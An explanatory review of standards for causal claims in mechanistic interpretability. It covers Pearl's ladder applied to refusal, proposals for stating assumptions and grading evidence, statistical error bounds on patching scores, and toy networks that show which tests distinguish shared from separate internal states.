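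A transplant between task families can therefore fail even when the network represents the same kind of information for both, because the formats may differ. Fitting a translation between the formats can reveal the common content. But if the network has no such translation of its own, it still uses separate states for the two families, and having content in common does not count as causal reuse.

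## Which combination of tests does each claim need?

Ma and colleagues say their conclusion depends on the operations, candidate organisations and tests they chose. Any claim about how a network is organised depends on similar choices, so researchers need a way to decide which tests a given claim requires. They have proposed standards for the wording of claims, the assumptions behind them, the amount of evidence for them and the precision of the scores.

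### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung is association, or whether two things occur together. The middle rung is intervention, or what happens when somebody changes one of them. The top rung is counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

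| Rung | Question | What a positive result justifies | What it does not justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does altering the activations change how often the chatbot refuses? | Altering them changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new kinds of attack |
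| Counterfactual | On one harmful prompt that the chatbot answered, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have caused a refusal on that prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

Counterfactual claims are easier to check in a neural network than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice and alter one state the second time, while a doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Joshi and colleagues still consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable, partly because the researcher also has to specify what stays fixed. If she ablates the name movers in GPT-2 small and lets the backup heads respond, the right answer's lead shrinks only a little. If she holds the backup heads at their original outputs, it shrinks more. Both results show what would have happened without the name movers, but under different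 assumptions about the rest of the network.

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to find out how often wording goes beyond the evidence. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned a rung to each claim's method and a rung to its wording. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5 per cent of the claims the model could score. In a typical case, the method was a patching experiment, but the wording referred to "the circuit" or to a component that "encodes" something.

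That percentage is only a rough estimate. The scoring rules put "encodes" and "represents" on the third rung whatever the writer meant, and made no allowance for hedges such as "may". Seven language models classified the wording with only moderate agreement, and a second run of the same model gave 41.9 per cent. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how easily readers could misunderstand a claim, not how many findings are wrong.

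The ladder is less helpful for claims about reuse. Copying the whole hidden state into another run and copying h1 alone are both interventions, but only the second distinguishes network A from network B. The ladder can therefore be used to identify a probing result described as a mechanism, but not an intervention on too large a unit.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions that connect a result to a causal claim. They distinguish validation, which measures what changed after an intervention, from identification, which explains why that change is evidence for one mechanism. A large patching effect provides validation, but it identifies a mechanism only if the patch did not act through a normally inactive pathway. That assumption is false in network C.

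Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section dedicated to such assumptions, although six discussed some. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have noticed a section in the body of a paper. The evidence about full papers comes from the first ten, which Lin and Liu selected deliberately and only one person coded.

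The coding of those ten also seems harsh in places, because a paper can test an assumption without having a section that names it. Lin and Liu record no test in Wang and colleagues' paper that could have falsified its assumptions, but Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it was not.

The proposed rule has five steps:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
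2. If it is, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would follow if the key assumptions were false.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes reporting steps that put more weight on statistics. Researchers should state which behaviour they want to explain, which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. The error of an explanation e is then

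L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer that e predicts),

where D measures the difference between two answers. The researchers should report how large this error is for the best explanation, how much the result varies with the data and the analysis, how it compares with null models, and whether other explanations do equally well.

These checks matter because more data reduces random error but cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same results for the tests already run. That requires a new test for which their predictions differ. In network B, for example, swapping h1 alone shows whether both operations read h1, while swapping h1 and h2 together never does.

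### Grading the evidence

Another approach is to grade how well established a claim is. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of an online project on evidence in interpretability, sets out five grades. Each grade also requires everything the lower grades require.

| Grade | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the components does more harm than removing a random set of the same size |
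| Mechanistically supported | The components are sufficient for the behaviour, matter less for unrelated behaviours and give consistent results |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the finding holds for new prompts or another model size |
| Validated within scope | The function of every component is known, and a new numerical prediction has come true |

A claim's weakest kind of evidence limits its grade, so a dramatic patching result cannot compensate for an unreliable measurement. Two verdicts are outside the scale. A claim is disconfirmed if the evidence contradicts it, and underdetermined if the evidence fits several explanations equally well. The project's example of an underdetermined claim concerns the circuit for completing Python documentation, which might track which variable name belongs where or might copy whatever is at a fixed distance. Nobody has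 run the experiment that would decide between these explanations.

The indirect-object circuit gets the second grade. In the example verdict in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2*, ablating the circuit reduces the logit difference about six times as much as ablating a random set of heads of the same size. That page treats sufficiency as an open question because the circuit performs worse under resample ablation, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* lists sufficiency among the circuit's strongest points. Assigning a grade evidently takes considerable judgement, even with written criteria.

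### How precise is the score?

Most papers report a patching or faithfulness score as a single number, although it comes from a limited sample of prompts and interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to attach error bounds. If each run gives a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, the average over n independent runs is within

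√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

of the true average with at least 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 runs, this is 0.043.

The bound is no longer valid if the researcher checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance to get a good score by luck. Asiaee therefore uses bounds that hold at every check simultaneously. The simplest gives 0.095 at 1,000 runs, more than twice the width of the original bound. A more elaborate bound becomes narrower when the scores vary little between runs. On indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, the simple bound was about 0.070 after 2,000 runs and the elaborate one about 0.005. Establishing that a 13-head circuit restores at least 90 per cent of the model's performance on average took 102 runs with the elaborate bound and 1,875 with the simple one.

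A circuit with only three heads passed the same threshold after 110 runs. Precise scores therefore cannot determine which circuit is the right explanation. The scoring also caps values at 100 per cent, which hides the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found on individual prompts.

The score also depends on which interventions the researcher samples. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version of it. The two agreed 99 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Asiaee acknowledges that error bounds cannot show whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

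For claims about reuse, researchers should calculate bounds for each consumer. With the formula for a fixed number of runs, measuring one consumer's success rate to within five percentage points takes 738 runs. Measuring five consumers' rates that precisely takes 1,060 runs each, because the 5 per cent chance of error is split across all five.

### What each claim requires

Combining these standards with the known weaknesses of each test gives the following minimum requirements.

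| Claim | Minimum tests | Required controls | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | A probe beats guessing on new inputs | Inputs with different surface cues; if the claim credits the network, also a control task, a classifier that sees only the input and a random network | Whether the network uses the information |
| Influence | Altering the state changes the output as predicted | An equally large change elsewhere in the layer; a patch from a run where the property is the same | Whether the state has this effect in ordinary runs |
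| Natural use | Holding the state at its old value blocks the effect of a change in the input | Altered states that stay close to natural ones; separate tests of the parts of a direction; matched paths elsewhere | Whether backups hide further use; which other computations read the state |
| Causal reuse | The natural-use test on one fine-grained state, separately for several consumers, including some left out of the search; a search for a smaller change that affects only one consumer | Unrelated functions keep working; matched controls for each consumer; a measured false-positive rate | Consumers that nobody tested; other descriptions that fit equally well |
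| Uniqueness | Experiments that rule out every rival explanation | Evidence that the experiments detect each rival in networks known to work that way | Rivals that nobody has thought of |

A claim that information is present in a network's state needs no intervention, since it concerns only what the state contains. If a researcher claims that the network extracted the information, she needs the extra controls, because a probe may compute the property itself or detect it from the choice of words. She needs to compare the network with a random one only if she also claims that training produced the result.

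For claims of influence, the control patches rule out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have changed the answer. They would also have prevented a natural mistake in Quirke's study. Besides the clock-time head in Qwen, Quirke tested seven heads or sets of heads in a Llama model and a Mistral model. Restoring their normal activations repaired at least 83 per cent of the damage from ablating them, but copying those activations into a different prompt never cleanly transferred the operation. The copies had almost no effect, the opposite effect, or no more effect than a control.

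Failed tests also need controls. Quirke checked the transfer method on three small transformers trained to add and subtract. One of them formed a compact state for the operation, and altering it switched the operation 94 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for the strongest control. The other two formed no such state, so they provided no test of the method. In Qwen, a similar method could supply a task when the prompt did not specify one, but could not override an explicit instruction. A failed transfer is therefore only weak evidence that a language model has no portable state.

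To show natural use, the researcher has to start by changing the input, so that the network produces the signal itself. She also has to split any direction she tests into its parts, because holding network C at its old value along a misleading direction seems to block both operations.

Causal reuse needs the most tests because many other kinds of organisation can be mistaken for it. The claim has to specify a small state at a particular layer. Each consumer of that state needs its own result, because an average can hide a consumer that is unaffected. The test should change one piece of information at a time and leave unrelated functions intact, which rules out general damage and cases like network D.

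Testing consumers left out of the search guards against a state fitted only to the operations the researcher chose. Writing the prediction down beforehand makes this check stronger. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes registering predictions before generating the test data and varying the strength of each intervention. In network C, the patch along the misleading direction has no effect until it exceeds half strength, when h3 passes 0.25 and both answers flip. A sudden jump like this is a good reason to investigate whether the pathway is normally inactive, but it does not prove that it is.

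The false-positive rate should come from networks that perform the same operations without sharing the state, including some like B and some like D. Ma and colleagues used 12 such networks, which were too few to establish a low rate.

Méloux and colleagues found many perfect explanations for tiny XOR networks, so it may not be possible to show that an explanation of a large model is the only one. A more realistic aim is to list the explanations that pass every test and say which differences between them matter.

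### The tests on networks A, B and C

The next table applies the main tests to three of the constructed networks. Network A reads z from h1 for both reporting and comparing. Networks B and C use h1 for reporting and h2 for comparing, and C also has a normally inactive pathway through h3. For each test that alters a state, the table shows which operations the test affects, assuming the two runs have different values of z.

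| Test | Network A | Network B | Network C | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check ordinary answers | All correct | All correct | All correct | None |
| Probe the whole state for z | 100% accurate | 100% accurate | 100% accurate | None |
| Find the shortest code for ordinary states | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | None |
| Copy the whole state from another run | Both | Both | Both | None |
| Copy h1 alone | Both | Reporting | Reporting | A–B, A–C |
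| Change the input but hold h1 at its old value | Both | Reporting | Reporting | A–B, A–C |
| Copy the value along (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 | Neither | Neither | Both | A–C, B–C |
| The same copy, with h3 kept at 0 | Neither | Neither | Neither | None |

Only the tests that isolate h1 distinguish the shared network from the two local ones. Probing each number separately would also reveal a difference, because h2 contains z in B and C but not in A. But this would not show how the network is organised, because a probe cannot detect which number each operation reads.

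The last two rows belong together because copying the value along the misleading direction makes C look shared, and keeping h3 at 0 shows that it isn't. A researcher who only wants to know about reuse doesn't need to distinguish B from C, since both keep separate copies in ordinary runs, but she does need the last test to avoid classifying C with A.

In these examples we know which number to copy. In a large network, the researcher has to search for a change that affects one consumer and not the other, and the search may miss it. Failing to find such a change is evidence of sharing only if the same search reliably finds one in networks like B.

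### When tests agree for the same wrong reason

Several tests that point to the same conclusion are more convincing than one if they don't all make the same errors. Suppose three tests each wrongly label 10 per cent of local networks as shared. If their errors are independent, all three will mislabel the same network in only 0.1 per cent of cases. If they all mislabel the same networks, that figure is 10 per cent, and the second and third tests add nothing.

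Network B shows how this can happen even with tests from fields as different as supervised learning, causal analysis and information theory. Patching along a probe's direction, swapping h1 and h2 together, and comparing code lengths in ordinary runs all suggest that B has one shared state. But all three depend on the assumption that two copies which always agree can count as one state. Adding more tests that depend on it would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

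Mechanistic Validity requires agreement between methods that would fail for different reasons, and counts repeating one method with new settings only as replication. Its strongest example is induction heads, where attention patterns, weights, changes during training, comparisons between models and ablation all support the same account. For claims about reuse, at least one test has to distinguish a single shared component from separate copies. Measuring error rates on networks whose structure is known also helps, provided researchers measure how often the whole combination of tests is wrong instead of multiplying the error rates of the individual tests.

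### How strict should the standard be?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability should aim for such detailed explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from reverse-engineering networks. The team now focuses on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a practical goal, and recommends trying simple methods such as prompting and probing before developing new ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the change as a way to work on safety problems in current models.

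The argument has merit because many uses don't require a unique explanation. Someone who only wants to monitor z can read h1 in network A or B without knowing which network it is. Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks need different amounts of detail. Sorting inputs into two classes requires only that the right information be linearly readable. Steering a model may require the right group of directions, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating it from the rest.

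Strict standards could also discourage exploration. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, call for shared guidelines but think the field benefited from its early freedom. They want the guidelines to set minimal requirements, remain open to revision and serve as "guides, not doctrines". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, and Lin and Liu would apply their rule only to papers that make causal claims. These exemptions are reasonable as long as the exempt papers describe their findings as hypotheses. Lin and Liu also recognise that a required section on assumptions could become boilerplate.

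Lan and colleagues support their argument for standards with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results hard to compare. This example shows that peer review can miss such problems, but also that ordinary research resolved the conflict without a formal auditing system.

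The amount of work the controls take depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that shuffling labels, rotating hidden states or randomising one block requires no retraining, and that researchers can reuse saved activations to estimate uncertainty. The workload is therefore a weak excuse for leaving basic controls out of a probing study. It is a better objection to the requirements for causal reuse, which involve training dozens of networks and testing every consumer separately. A researcher without the resources for this can still publish the result as evidence of influence or natural use.

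Claims of usefulness need controls too. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They mention probes built on sparse autoencoders that stopped working well when the data changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a benchmark for usefulness can produce false discoveries without a null model. For example, if a monitor that reads hidden states catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and a keyword list catches 94 per cent, reading the hidden states adds very little.

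Trying simple methods first also gives pragmatic researchers a baseline, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. They disagree more about how much a researcher needs to understand once a tool beats that baseline, which depends on how the tool will be used. Suppose an engineer finds that z is wrong and corrects h1. In network A, this fixes both reporting and comparison. In network B, it fixes the reports, but comparisons still use the old value, and a test of reporting alone would miss the problem.
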